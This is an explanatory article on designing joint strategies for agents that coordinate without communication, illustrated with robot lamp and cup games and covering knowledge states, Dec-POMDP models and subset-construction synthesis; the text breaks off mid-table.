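# Coordinating AI agents without communication: when a joint strategy can be guaranteed and computed

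## Reaching a shared goal without messages

Coordination without communication is the problem of getting several agents to a shared goal when they cannot exchange messages while they act. An *agent* here is anything that takes in information and picks actions, such as a robot, a program or a person. A designer decides beforehand what each agent should do in every situation it may meet, and gives each agent its own instructions. Each agent then follows its instructions using only what it observes itself.

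*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) describes communication between agents as often "costly or impossible". Its example is a pair of robots pushing a box. Exchanging messages takes time away from pushing, so a planner has to decide what each robot does between messages, when it has only its own sensors to go on.

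An agent's *strategy* specifies an action for everything the agent may have observed. A *joint strategy* is one strategy for each agent, and the designer chooses all of them together before the agents start. Other authors call a joint strategy a "joint policy" or "strategy profile".

Economists took up the problem early. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began the study of organisations with an especially simple kind, the team, which Radner (2018) defines as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Computer scientists came to the problem from circuit design. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, traces it to 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church asked for a way to turn a logical formula into a circuit that satisfies it on every possible input. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed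 reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, then asked for several programs at once, one per processor. In artificial intelligence, the problem became central planning for agents that act separately. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces that idea from team theory to current methods in which agents learn together and then act separately.

Three questions about such a team are easy to confuse. Does a joint strategy exist that is certain to reach the goal? Can an algorithm find one, or establish that there is none? Would agents that each choose for themselves, without being given a plan, end up with strategies that fit together? A team may have a joint strategy that no practical computation would find. It may also have several that are easy to find, and still fail because its members chose different ones.

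### Two robots and a lamp

A lamp is either red or green. Robot 1 can see it, but robot 2 cannot. Each robot has a red button and a green button and presses one of them once, without seeing which button the other robot presses.

The lamp's colour is the *state* of this world. The robots do not control it, and everything a team does not control can be treated as the choice of an extra player, *Nature*. Nature has no aims, but treating it as a player ensures that the designer considers every possible turn of events. What an agent sees of the state is its *observation*. Robot 1 observes either red or green, while robot 2 has the same blank observation whatever the colour. Two states *look alike* to an agent if they give it the same observation. In a game with a single move, the agent has to act the same way in both because it cannot tell them apart.

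Under this restriction, Robot 1 picks one button for a red lamp and one for a green lamp, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 strategies: always press red, always press green, copy the lamp, or press the opposite colour. Robot 2 has only 2 strategies, which makes 8 joint strategies. We can test these against two goals: the colour goal, which requires both robots to press the lamp's colour, and the matching goal, which requires only that they press the same button as each other.

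| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Colour goal reached when | Matching goal reached when |
|---|---|---|---|
| always red | red | lamp is red | always |
| always red | green | never | never |
| always green | red | never | never |
| always green | green | lamp is green | always |
| copy the lamp | red | lamp is red | lamp is red |
| copy the lamp | green | lamp is green | lamp is green |
| opposite colour | red | never | lamp is green |
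| opposite colour | green | never | lamp is red |

A *guaranteed* joint strategy, also called a winning one, reaches the goal whatever Nature does. None of the 8 joint strategies is guaranteed to reach the colour goal, because robot 2 presses the same button under both colours. That button is wrong for one of the colours, and the goal then fails whatever robot 1 does.

For the matching goal, only 2 of the 8 joint strategies win, and in both of them robot 1 ignores the lamp. This is a little surprising, because only robot 1 can see the lamp. But if robot 1's choice depends on the colour, robot 2 cannot match it under both colours, so the pair fails under one of them. A strategy that would be sensible for an agent working alone can therefore be useless or even harmful in a team.

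The matching goal also shows why it matters who chooses. A designer can pick either winning pair and tell each robot its half. Berwanger and Mathew (2014), in *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps*, make the general point that central planning removes the risk of players miscoordinating because they are unsure of one another's strategies. Two robots with no plan do run that risk, and if each picks a colour by tossing its own coin, they press different buttons half the time. People often do better than chance, and researchers have looked at whether artificial agents can too. In *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017), each agent plans the whole problem and reasons about what the others could contribute. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests more than 20 language models on choices that have to match.

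### Certain success and probable success

No joint strategy guarantees the colour goal, but one may still succeed most of the time. If the lamp is red nine times in ten, robot 1 can copy the lamp while robot 2 always presses red, and the pair succeeds with probability 0.9. That is good enough for many purposes, but the designer has to know how often the lamp is red to rely on it.

Suppose the designer has no idea which colour the lamp will be. If robot 2 always presses the same colour, the pair is certain to fail in the worst case. If robot 2 instead tosses a fair coin while robot 1 copies the lamp, the pair succeeds with probability 1/2 under either colour. No joint strategy does better in the worst case. If robot 2 presses red with probability q, the pair succeeds with probability at most q when the lamp is red and at most 1 − q when it is green, and the smaller of the two is never above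 1/2.

In longer games, the gap between guaranteeing success and achieving it with some probability can be wider, and it can depend on who randomises. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that have to get an object past a sliding door. At every step each robot pushes left or right, and the environment opens one of the two sides. If both robots push towards the open side, the object goes through. If both push towards the closed side, nothing happens and they try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

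No joint strategy is guaranteed to succeed here, because the environment may open the wrong side every time. Suppose each robot tosses its own fair coin at every step. Whichever side is open, the object goes through with probability 1/4, stays put with probability 1/4 and breaks with probability 1/2. Steps on which it stays put change nothing, so the chance that it eventually goes through is 1/4 divided by 3/4, which is 1/3. Brice and colleagues report that no other way of randomising separately does better against an environment that responds to the team's strategy. If the robots instead share one coin, hidden from the environment, they always push the same way, so the object never breaks and each step succeeds with probability 1/2. The chance that the object has not gone through after ten steps is below one in a thousand, and over an unlimited number of steps the probability of success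 is 1.

Success with probability 1 is still not a guarantee, because an endless run of bad tosses is possible in principle, but most engineers would accept it. The larger difference, between 1/3 and 1, comes entirely from a shared coin. These figures assume that the team fixes its strategy first and the environment then chooses the response that is worst for the team. If the environment had to commit first, the robots could both keep pushing towards a side that it opens with positive probability, and they would get the object through with probability 1 without a coin.

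### What each robot knows

The table solves the lamp game by brute force, but explaining the result, or predicting it in a game too big for a table, requires a more exact account of what each agent knows. Here, an agent knows something if its information rules out every alternative. This definition assumes nothing about whether agents have minds.

An agent's *knowledge state* is the set of states it still considers possible, given what it has done and observed. When the lamp is red, robot 1's knowledge state is {red} and robot 2's is {red, green}. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state the agent considers possible. In symbols, agent i knows a fact in state s exactly when Pᵢ(s) ⊆ F, where Pᵢ(s) is agent i's knowledge state when the true state is s, and F is the set of states in which the fact holds. Berwanger and Mathew apply the same definition to whole histories of play.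 With one press each, the history is just the colour of the lamp.

*First-order* knowledge is about the state of the world, such as robot 1's knowledge that the lamp is red. *Higher-order* knowledge is about what agents know. Robot 2 has some higher-order knowledge even though it does not know the colour. It knows that robot 1 knows the colour, because this is true whether the lamp is red or green. Robot 1 also knows that robot 2 does not know the colour. Both inferences assume that the robots know the rules of the game, including who can see what.

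*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) ranks the ways a group can hold knowledge by strength. The weakest is *distributed knowledge*, which is what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows. The two robots have distributed knowledge of the lamp's colour, but this doesn't help them achieve the colour goal, because an agent can act only on its own information and robot 2 has none.

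A fact is *mutual knowledge* if every agent knows it. It is *common knowledge* if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students have each learned that the instructor will be late. This fact is mutual knowledge, though each student may think nobody else has heard it. Once a student says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

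A small change to the lamp game produces the same gap. Suppose robot 2 has a sensor for the lamp, but robot 1 cannot tell whether the sensor works. There are now four states, one for each combination of lamp colour and sensor condition. If the lamp is red and the sensor works, both robots know that the lamp is red, so this is mutual knowledge. But robot 1 considers it possible that the sensor is broken, in which case robot 2 would consider a green lamp possible. Robot 1 therefore does not know that robot 2 knows the colour.

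Chains like this one give a practical test for common knowledge, which Berwanger and Mathew state precisely. A chain starts at the true state, and each step moves to a state that some agent cannot tell apart from the current one. The chain can be any length, and different steps can use different agents. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state such a chain can reach. Here two steps are enough to reach a green lamp, so "the lamp is red" is not common knowledge. "The lamp is red or green" is common knowledge, and so is the joint strategy in a centrally planned team. This matters because some joint actions cannot succeed without common knowledge.

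### Having an algorithm find the joint strategy

*Synthesising* a joint strategy means using an algorithm to produce it. The algorithm takes a description of the agents, what Nature can do and the goal, and either outputs a strategy for each agent or reports that no guaranteed joint strategy exists. Berwanger and Mathew divide the work into deciding whether a winning joint strategy exists and constructing one if it does. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) notes that algorithms for deciding whether a solution exists typically show that one does by building it.

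Synthesis is more attractive than trial and error because its output is correct for every choice Nature has. Someone who tested the robots only under a red lamp would accept several joint strategies in the table that fail under a green lamp.

For the lamp game, the algorithm can simply try all 8 joint strategies under both colours, which makes 16 cases. The search grows quickly if the lamp changes colour at random before each of several presses and robot 1 can use everything it has seen so far, an ability called *perfect recall*. Over three presses, robot 1 can face 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different situations and must choose a button in each, so it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 strategies. Over five presses, there are 62 situations and more than four quintillion strategies. Amato gives the general pattern for a fixed number of steps: the number of strategies each agent has grows with an exponent that contains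 the number of observations raised to the power of the number of steps, and multiplying the agents' totals gives the number of joint strategies. With no limit on the number of steps, there are infinitely many strategies, and Pnueli and Rosner proved that for programs on several processors no algorithm can answer the existence question in every case.

Practical algorithms therefore often search only some of the possible strategies, so their failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. The search through all 8 joint strategies proves that the colour goal has no guaranteed solution, but a search limited to *memoryless* strategies, which use only the current observation, can miss solutions that need memory. Suppose a single robot sees the lamp, waits for the light to go out, and only then has to press the lamp's colour. No memoryless strategy can guarantee success, because the robot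 observes the same thing at the moment of pressing whichever colour the lamp was. A robot that can store one bit can remember the colour and press correctly every time.

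## Writing the problem down as a formal model

When an algorithm searches for a joint strategy, its result applies only to the problem as specified. The designer must first write down who acts, what can happen after each joint action, what each agent sees and what counts as success. A mistake in any of these can make a solvable problem look unsolvable, or produce a guarantee that fails once the agents start acting.

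*Knowledge-based strategies for multi-agent teams playing against Nature* (Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg, 2022) defines a six-part model called a multi-agent game with imperfect information against Nature. "Imperfect information" means that an agent may be unable to tell which state the game is in.

With one more step, the lamp game illustrates all six parts. As before, a lamp turns red or green and only robot 1 sees it. Robot 1 then presses a button while robot 2 waits, and robot 2 presses one while robot 1 waits. The team wins if both robots press the lamp's colour, and loses at the first wrong press. Robot 2 does not see which button robot 1 pressed. Gurov and colleagues use an example of the same form, with left and right in place of the colours.

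### The six parts of the game

In symbols, the game is G = (Agt, Loc, l₀, Act, Δ, Obs). Loc stands for "locations", the paper's word for states.

| Part | Meaning | In the two-step lamp game |
|---|---|---|
| Agt | the agents | robot 1 and robot 2 |
| Loc | the states, usually finitely many | start, red, green, red-pressed, green-pressed, win, lose |
| l₀ | the state in which every play begins | start |
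| Act | the joint actions, with one action from each agent | each robot can wait, press red or press green, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Δ | the transitions, each a triple of a state, a joint action and a possible next state | 12 triples |
| Obs | for each agent, a division of the states into blocks that look alike to it | robot 1: every state in a block of its own; robot 2: {start}, {red, green}, {red-pressed, green-pressed}, {win}, {lose} |

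In the state "red-pressed", the lamp is red and robot 1 has correctly pressed red. In each round of a play, every agent picks an action, and then Nature picks the next state from those that Δ allows. If both robots wait in the start state, Δ allows both red and green, so Nature chooses the lamp's colour. Everywhere else in this game, the joint action determines the next state. Nature may be a random process, but Δ records only which states are possible, not how likely they are.

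If Δ has no triple for a given state and joint action, that action is unavailable in that state. In the red state, for instance, robot 1 has to press something, because Δ has no triple for that state in which both robots wait.

Each agent's blocks form a *partition*, which means that every state belongs to exactly one block. So if an agent cannot tell a first state from a second, or the second from a third, it cannot tell the first from the third either. A partition of temperatures therefore cannot represent a thermometer that separates 20 degrees from 22 but not 20 from 21 or 21 from 22. The designer can still model such a thermometer by making the displayed reading part of the state.

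Gurov and colleagues also assume that the agents all know the game, and that this is common knowledge. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) notes that the vast majority of work on the probabilistic version of the problem makes the same assumption.

The team has no guaranteed joint strategy, for the same reason as in the one-step game. If robot 1 presses correctly, robot 2 observes {start}, {red, green} and {red-pressed, green-pressed}, in that order, whichever colour the lamp is. Robot 2 therefore presses the same button for both colours. Perfect recall doesn't help, because the whole sequence of observations is the same.

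### Adding probabilities, rewards and a deadline

Most research on planning for such teams uses a richer model, the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and joint action. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) writes the model as a tuple of agents, states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, observations and an observation function. Bernstein and colleagues spell out the three functions for m agents:

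- P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the probability that joint action (a¹, …, aᵐ) leads from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the expected reward for taking that joint action in s. The whole team shares it.
- O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′) is the probability that the agents observe o¹, …, oᵐ after the joint action has led to s′.

The question is then whether some joint strategy earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps, where T is the *horizon*. Suppose the lamp is red nine times in ten, the team earns 10 for winning and nothing otherwise, and the horizon is 3 steps. If robot 1 copies the lamp and robot 2 always presses red, the expected reward is 9. The answer is yes for K = 9 and no for K = 10.

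When K is 10, the maximum reward, and the number of steps is fixed, the question is again whether a joint strategy can guarantee success. Every possible losing play then has positive probability, so it lowers the expected reward below 10. With unlimited steps, the two questions differ, because a joint strategy can succeed with probability 1 without guaranteeing success.

Brafman, Shani and Zilberstein (2013), in *Qualitative Planning under Partial Observability in Multi-Agent Domains*, keep the horizon but drop the probabilities and rewards. Their qualitative Dec-POMDP, or QDec-POMDP, is a tuple ⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, δ, {Ωᵢ}, ω, G, T⟩. I is the set of agents, S is the set of states, and b₀ is the set of possible initial states. Agent i has actions Aᵢ and observations Ωᵢ. The function δ gives the set of possible next states, ω gives the set of possible joint observations, G is the set of goal states,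 and T is the horizon. A joint strategy is a solution if every state it can lead to at time T is a goal state. A team that reaches a goal state early must still be in one at time T, which the designer can ensure by making goal states impossible to leave.

| | Game against Nature | Dec-POMDP | QDec-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | any from a set | drawn with known probabilities | any from a set |
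| Observations | fixed by the state | drawn with known probabilities | any from a set |
| Success | a goal that the designer states separately | expected total reward of at least K | every state at time T is a goal state |
| Number of steps | unlimited | usually T | T |

A Dec-POMDP requires probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know how often the lamp is red has to guess, and the resulting expected reward is no more reliable than the guess. A model without probabilities avoids this problem but treats rare and common events alike. The horizon also affects whether a solution exists. If a team needs five steps to be sure of success, it has no solution at T = 4, but that doesn't show that none exists when the number of steps is unlimited.

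A noisy sensor can make success likely without guaranteeing it. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) points out that even agents who could share all their observations instantly might not know the true state. Suppose both robots see the same colour sensor, which reads correctly 95 times in 100, and the two colours are equally likely. If both press the colour it shows, they succeed with probability 0.95. The game against Nature can represent this sensor if each state records both the lamp's colour and the sensor's reading. Each reading is then compatible with both colours, so no joint strategy is guaranteed to succeed, just as if the robots had no sensor. A designer who wants a guarantee must either argue that the sensor never errs or bound its errors, for example by assuming that at most one of three readings is wrong.

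The models also differ in what they assume the agents know at the start. Bernstein and colleagues fix a single initial state, while *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) uses a joint probability distribution over the initial state and the agents' first observations. In the finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs of *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007), all agents begin with the same information and receive private information only afterwards. If the real robots start with different information, the designer can add an earlier state in which Nature's first move gives each robot its information, as the start state in the lamp game does.

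The model's size also depends on how the designer writes it down. Brafman and colleagues modelled two agents pushing three boxes on a 3 × 3 grid, a problem with 59,049 states and 121 joint actions. The model took up over a gigabyte in the traditional Dec-POMDP file format, which lists transitions one by one. Their own description took up less than 15 kilobytes because it builds states from simple facts, such as where a box is, and specifies how each action affects those facts.

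### Choosing what counts as success

A *reachability* goal, such as "reach the win state", requires the team to enter one of a set of states at some point. A *safety* goal, such as "never enter the lose state", requires it to stay within a set of states throughout. In the two-step lamp game, the same joint strategies achieve both goals because every play ends in either the win state or the lose state. If Δ let the robots wait forever, they could achieve the safety goal by pressing nothing. When a safety goal is oddly easy to achieve, the designer has often forgotten to require progress.

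The designer also has to decide how much of Nature's behaviour the joint strategy must withstand. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification*, give three definitions for a QDec-POMDP without a horizon:

- A *weak plan* reaches the goal in at least one possible play.
- A *strong plan* has some number N such that every play of at least N steps reaches the goal.
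- A *strong cyclic plan* never loses the possibility of reaching the goal: every play either has reached it or can still continue in a way that does.

In the lamp game, "robot 1 copies the lamp and robot 2 always presses red" is a weak plan because it works if the lamp is red. It isn't strong cyclic, because the team cannot recover after robot 2 presses red under a green lamp. The two robots with the sliding door have a strong cyclic plan, in which both keep pushing left, since they can try again whenever the right side opens. This plan fails against an opponent who always opens the right side, so relying on a strong cyclic plan is justified only if the designer has good reason to think that Nature is not an opponent.

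A guaranteed joint strategy for a reachability goal is a strong plan. The definition of a strong plan requires a deadline N, while Gurov and colleagues require only that every infinite play reaches the goal, but the two conditions are equivalent in a finite game. If there were no deadline, there would be plays of every length that miss the goal. Since Nature has only finitely many options at each step, some infinite play would then also miss it, by König's lemma.

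Weak plans are still useful for checking a model. If a problem has no weak plan, the team cannot reach the goal even with the most favorable moves by Nature, and the designer has probably left out a transition.

Another decision is whether any agent must be able to tell that the team has succeeded. Gurov and colleagues call a goal *observable* for an agent if its goal states make up whole blocks of that agent's partition, so that the agent can always tell whether the current state is a goal state. A reachability goal is observable for the team if at least one agent can observe it at some point, and a safety goal is observable if at least one agent can observe it at every point in time. They prove their results for this definition but concede that it may not suit every application. For example, a robot that has to stop working once a tank is full needs to observe this itself, and it doesn't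 help if only another robot can.

### What a strategy may depend on

A perfect-recall strategy maps every possible sequence of observations to an action. The sequence does not need to include the agent's own past actions, because the agent can work them out from its strategy and its past observations.

A finite-memory strategy lies between perfect recall and a memoryless strategy, which uses only the current observation. Gurov and colleagues define it as a machine with a finite set of memory states M and an initial state m₀. The function γ(m) gives the action for memory state m, and τ(m, o) gives the next memory state after observation o. The single robot in the earlier example sees the lamp, waits for the light to go out and then presses the lamp's colour. Its machine needs four memory states: "wait", "saw green", "press red" and "press green". It starts in "wait", stays there if the lamp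 is red and moves to "saw green" if the lamp is green. When the light goes out, it moves from "wait" to "press red", or from "saw green" to "press green". One bit for the colour is not enough, because the action depends only on the memory state, which must therefore also record whether the light has gone out.

The choice affects which strategies a search can find and whether a robot can store them. Brafman and colleagues write each agent's strategy as a tree, with an action at every node and a branch for every observation. With two possible observations and twenty steps, the tree has 2²⁰ − 1 nodes, which is over a million. Saffidine, Schwarzentruber and Zanuttini, in *Knowledge-Based Policies for Qualitative Decentralized POMDPs*, note that strategies over full histories are typically too large to store easily on board, and propose short programs that test what the agent knows. In *Risk-seeking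 conservative policy iteration*, agents act on a limited internal state instead of the whole history.

Perfect recall usually comes with an assumption about time. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) assumes *synchronous* perfect recall, under which two histories look alike to an agent only if they have the same length and the agent sees the same thing at each step. An agent can then count steps even when nothing it sees changes. Suppose robot 2 saw the same blank screen in the red, green, red-pressed and green-pressed states. With perfect recall and a shared clock, it would still know when to wait and when to press. Without memory, it would have to do the same thing at both steps, so it could not follow the rules of the game. Real machines often lack a shared clock, and checking such systems is a separate problem.

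### Seeing actions and knowing strategies

Gurov and colleagues distinguish four cases by asking whether the agents know each other's strategies and whether they see each other's actions. In the two-step lamp game, the answers for robot 2 give these results:

| | Robot 2 does not see robot 1's press | Robot 2 sees robot 1's press |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 does not know robot 1's strategy | no guaranteed joint strategy | guaranteed joint strategy |
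| Robot 2 knows robot 1's strategy | no guaranteed joint strategy | guaranteed joint strategy |

The team has a winning strategy only if robot 2 sees which button robot 1 pressed. Robot 2 can then base its choice of button on that press, so it has 4 strategies instead of 2, and the team has 16 joint strategies instead of 8. The only one that wins has robot 1 copy the lamp and robot 2 copy robot 1. In the model, the designer splits robot 2's block {red-pressed, green-pressed} into two.

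Knowing that robot 1's rule is to copy the lamp doesn't help robot 2 if robot 2 can't see the press. Robot 2 doesn't know what robot 1 observed, so it can't tell what robot 1 did.

According to Gurov and colleagues, agents in a deterministic system essentially merge into one agent if they know each other's strategies and see each other's actions. They do not simply merge once Nature has made a move, because perhaps none of them knows the current state, and each may have seen something different.

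Knowing each other's strategies never changes the answer in the table. Gurov and colleagues, who credit the observation to Dietmar Berwanger, explain informally that the designer can already use this knowledge when choosing the strategies. Suppose robot 2 knows robot 1's strategy σ₁ and takes the action f(h, σ₁) after observing a history h. The designer chose σ₁, so they can compute this action for every h in advance and give robot 2 the strategy σ₂(h) = f(h, σ₁). Robot 2 then acts the same way without knowing σ₁. Conversely, a robot that knows σ₁ can always ignore it. The same joint strategies are therefore guaranteed in both cases.

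*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) uses the same idea in its planner, which runs before the agents start. At each step the planner chooses a rule for every agent at once, and in the worst case it receives no feedback from them.

### Signalling through actions

When one agent sees what another does, an action can carry information. In a variant of the two-step game, robot 1's press has no effect and only robot 2 must press the lamp's colour. Robot 2 sees robot 1's press, and 2 of the 16 joint strategies win. In one, robot 1 copies the lamp and robot 2 copies robot 1. In the other, robot 1 presses the opposite colour and robot 2 presses the opposite of what it sees. Each strategy is a code, and either works as long as both robots use the same one.

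Robot 2 doesn't need to understand the code. Its instructions could be "if robot 1 presses green, press red", and it would always press the right button without being able to conclude anything about the lamp. A guarantee concerns what the agents do, regardless of what they can infer.

Sierra Miranda and Studer work through this kind of inference in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Player a sees that b holds a 1 and c holds a 2, which the team should play in that order. If a tells b about the 1, b plays it. In a well-known tactic, a instead tells c about the 2 and relies on b to realise that a would do this only if b held the 1. The team then plays both cards after a single hint. They prove that b can draw this conclusion if b knows a's strategy. If b doesn't know it, b can't rule out that a would have given c the same hint even if b didn't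 hold the 1.

They add that the tactic is safe for a only if a also knows that b knows a's strategy. This requirement applies to players who must infer what a hint means. A designer can instead give b the rule "when a gives c that hint, play your leftmost card", and the team gets the benefit without this reasoning.

The substitution argument covers only goals about the state of the world. When the goal is about what the agents know, telling them the strategies can matter. Sierra Miranda and Studer also give an example in which two agents must agree on a value, meaning that the value must be common knowledge between them. Agent a chooses the value by a rule and does not announce the result, so the value becomes common knowledge only if a's strategy is common knowledge.

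Codes also mean that a designer who improves one strategy at a time can get stuck. Suppose both robots always press red and the colours are equally likely, so that they succeed half the time. Changing only robot 1's strategy doesn't help because robot 2 ignores any signal from robot 1, and changing only robot 2's doesn't help because robot 1 sends no signal. The robots can succeed every time, but only if both strategies change at once. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration* calls a joint strategy *person-by-person optimal*, as opposed to *globally optimal*, when no change to a single agent's strategy can improve it but a simultaneous change can.

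Agents can signal to each other by changing the state of the world, even when they can't see each other act. For example, a robot might leave a box in a particular corner for another robot to find. *Improved Knowledge Modeling and Its Use for Signaling in Multi-Agent Planning* (Shekhar, Brafman and Shani, 2021) presents a planner in which agents inform each other this way. So agents may still be able to communicate even if the designer rules out messages and hides their actions from one another.

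### Modelling errors and their signs

A common error is to leave a real signal out of the model. For example, robot 1's buttons might click at a different pitch for each colour, and robot 2 might have a microphone. If the states after the press do not record which button robot 1 pressed, or robot 2's partition puts those states in one block, the search will correctly find that the model has no guaranteed joint strategy. To test for a missing signal, people can play the robots' parts using only the robots' sensors. If they keep succeeding where the search found no strategy, the model is probably missing an observation. The modeller can fix this by recording the last joint action in the state and splitting the blocks of any agent that can detect it. This adds states, up to a total of 7 × 9 = 63 in the lamp game, though most of those combinations never occur.

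The opposite error is to give an agent information it will not have. In the lamp game, robot 2 can tell the lose state from the red-pressed and green-pressed states, so before its own press it learns whether robot 1 pressed correctly, even though nobody decided to give it a sensor for that. This does no harm here because the game is already lost, but in a game that allowed a second attempt, robot 2 could use the information. The sign of this error is a strategy in which an agent reacts to something it cannot detect. The designer can find it by tracing each observation in the finished strategy to a physical sensor.

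Plans for the whole team can go wrong in a similar way. A designer may write a single tree of joint actions that branches on what all the agents see together. Brafman and colleagues call such a tree *executable* only if each agent takes the same action at any two nodes it cannot tell apart. A tree that breaks this rule cannot be divided into separate strategies for the agents. In their box-pushing example, each of three cells may or may not contain a box, which gives 8 possible initial states. The agents start at opposite ends, and each can sense only the cell it is in. After agent 1 senses its box, it must act the same way whether or not agent 2 has found one.

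Missing transitions can produce false guarantees. Suppose a strategy tells robot 1 to wait in the red state, where waiting is unavailable. The play stops, so there is no infinite play, and a carelessly written program may report that every infinite play reaches the goal because there are none. Gurov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the designer never includes an unavailable action in a strategy. A program should check that this assumption holds. If simulated plays of a "winning" joint strategy stop short of the goal, that suggests the program did not check.

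Finally, the goal may be unobservable to every agent. If the win and lose states looked alike to both robots, the team could still win, but results that require an observable goal would no longer apply. Gurov and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to add a dummy agent that sees every state exactly and can only idle. The real agents keep the same strategies, and every goal becomes observable. If the enlarged game has no guaranteed joint strategy, neither does the original. If it has one, the designer still has to check whether any real agent can observe the goal. When only the dummy can, the real robots may reach the goal without being able to detect it, and a robot that has to stop or start another task at that point will need an extra sensor.

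## Computing what each agent knows and searching for a joint strategy

A search for a guaranteed strategy cannot try every rule for reacting to a history, because there are infinitely many histories. A *subset construction* replaces the history with the agent's knowledge state, the set of states it still considers possible. Reif introduced the method in 1984 for one agent with a safety goal. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues proved in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) that it works for any goal the agent can observe. The replacement doesn't lose winning strategies for one agent, but it can for a team.

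### Tracking one agent's knowledge

Suppose a single robot has to lift a cup of acid. It first grabs the cup, and Nature determines whether the grip is bad or good. Squeezing turns a bad grip into a good one and leaves a good grip unchanged. The robot wins if it lifts with a good grip, and spills the acid and loses if it lifts with a bad one. The five states are start, bad, good, win and lose. The robot has no grip sensor, so it can't tell bad from good.

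No memoryless strategy is guaranteed to win. A robot that always squeezes when it observes {bad, good} never lifts the cup, and one that always lifts spills the acid if the grip is bad. The robot needs to remember something, and its knowledge state turns out to be enough. After each step, it updates its knowledge state S by finding every state that its action could have led to and discarding those that don't fit what it now observes:

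S′ = Post(S, a) ∩ o, where Post(S, a) = {l′ : (l, a, l′) ∈ Δ for some l ∈ S}

Here a is the action and o is the block of states that the robot observes afterwards. The robot begins with S = {start}, and grabbing the cup changes S to {bad, good}. Squeezing changes S to {good}, because a squeeze leads to a good grip from either state. The robot observes the same block before and after the squeeze, but it now knows that the grip is good and can safely lift.

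The states of the *expanded game* are these knowledge states. It starts in {l₀}, and action a leads from S to S′ if S′ is not empty and S′ = Post(S, a) ∩ o for some observation o. Nature chooses only which observation the agent makes. The agent can always compute its own knowledge state, so the expanded game has perfect information. The example of the robot with the cup has five states, which have 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty subsets, but the robot can reach only five of these subsets: {start}, {bad, good}, {good}, {win} and {lose}.

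Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the agent has a guaranteed strategy in the original game exactly when it has one in the expanded game. If it has one in the expanded game, it can follow that strategy in the original game by updating its knowledge state as it goes. The true state is always in the knowledge state, so when the whole knowledge state lies inside the goal, the true state does too.

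The proof of the converse shows that every state in a reachable knowledge state is the end of some real play with the same actions and observations, so nature can do nothing in the expanded game that it could not do in the original. This part of the argument fails for teams.

The drawback is the size of the expanded game. A program can solve a reachability game with perfect information in time polynomial in the number of states and transitions. With imperfect information, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, a result that Chatterjee and colleagues credit to Reif, so any algorithm will take exponential time on some games.

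### Working backwards from the goal

To solve the expanded game, the program starts with the knowledge states in which the agent knows that it has reached the goal. Call this set W₀. It then repeatedly adds the knowledge states from which the agent can force its way into the set in one step:

Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ ∪ CPre(Wₙ)

CPre(W), the *controllable predecessors* of W, contains a knowledge state S if the agent has some action for which every transition from S leads into W. The action must be available in every state in S, since the agent doesn't know which of them is the true one. For the single robot, the computation runs as follows:

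| Round | Knowledge states added | Action that works there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {win} | none needed |
| 1 | {good} | lift |
| 2 | {bad} and {bad, good} | squeeze |
| 3 | {start} | grab |
| 4 | none | |

The computation stops when a round adds nothing. If the set then contains {start}, the actions in the last column make up a guaranteed strategy. If it doesn't, no guaranteed strategy exists, however much memory the agent has. Doyen and Raskin's *Games with Imperfect Information* also presents an algorithm that computes a set by repeating a step until nothing changes.

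Chatterjee and colleagues found a way to avoid building the expanded game. If an agent can win knowing only that the state is in S, it can also win knowing that the state is in a smaller part of S, because the same actions still work. The program therefore only has to store the winning sets that no other winning set contains. In the cup example, it can store {bad, good} and leave out {bad} and {good}. Chatterjee and colleagues call such a collection an *antichain* and compute the controllable predecessors directly on antichains.

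A negative answer means only that no strategy is guaranteed to win. As in the sliding-door game, an agent that randomises may still win with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which neither the player nor Nature has a strategy that is certain to win, so a negative answer doesn't mean that Nature can always prevent success. Finding strategies that win with probability 1 requires a different and more complicated construction.

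### Why a teammate is not part of Nature

Gurov and colleagues use a version of the cup game with two robots. Both have to grab the cup, and they can improve a bad grip only by squeezing at the same time. They then have to lift it at the same time. Robot 0 has a sensor that shows whether the grip is good, but robot 1 does not. Neither sees what the other does. With the same five states as before, the moves after the grab are:

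| State | Both squeeze | Both lift | One squeezes and one lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | good | lose | lose |
| good | good | win | lose |

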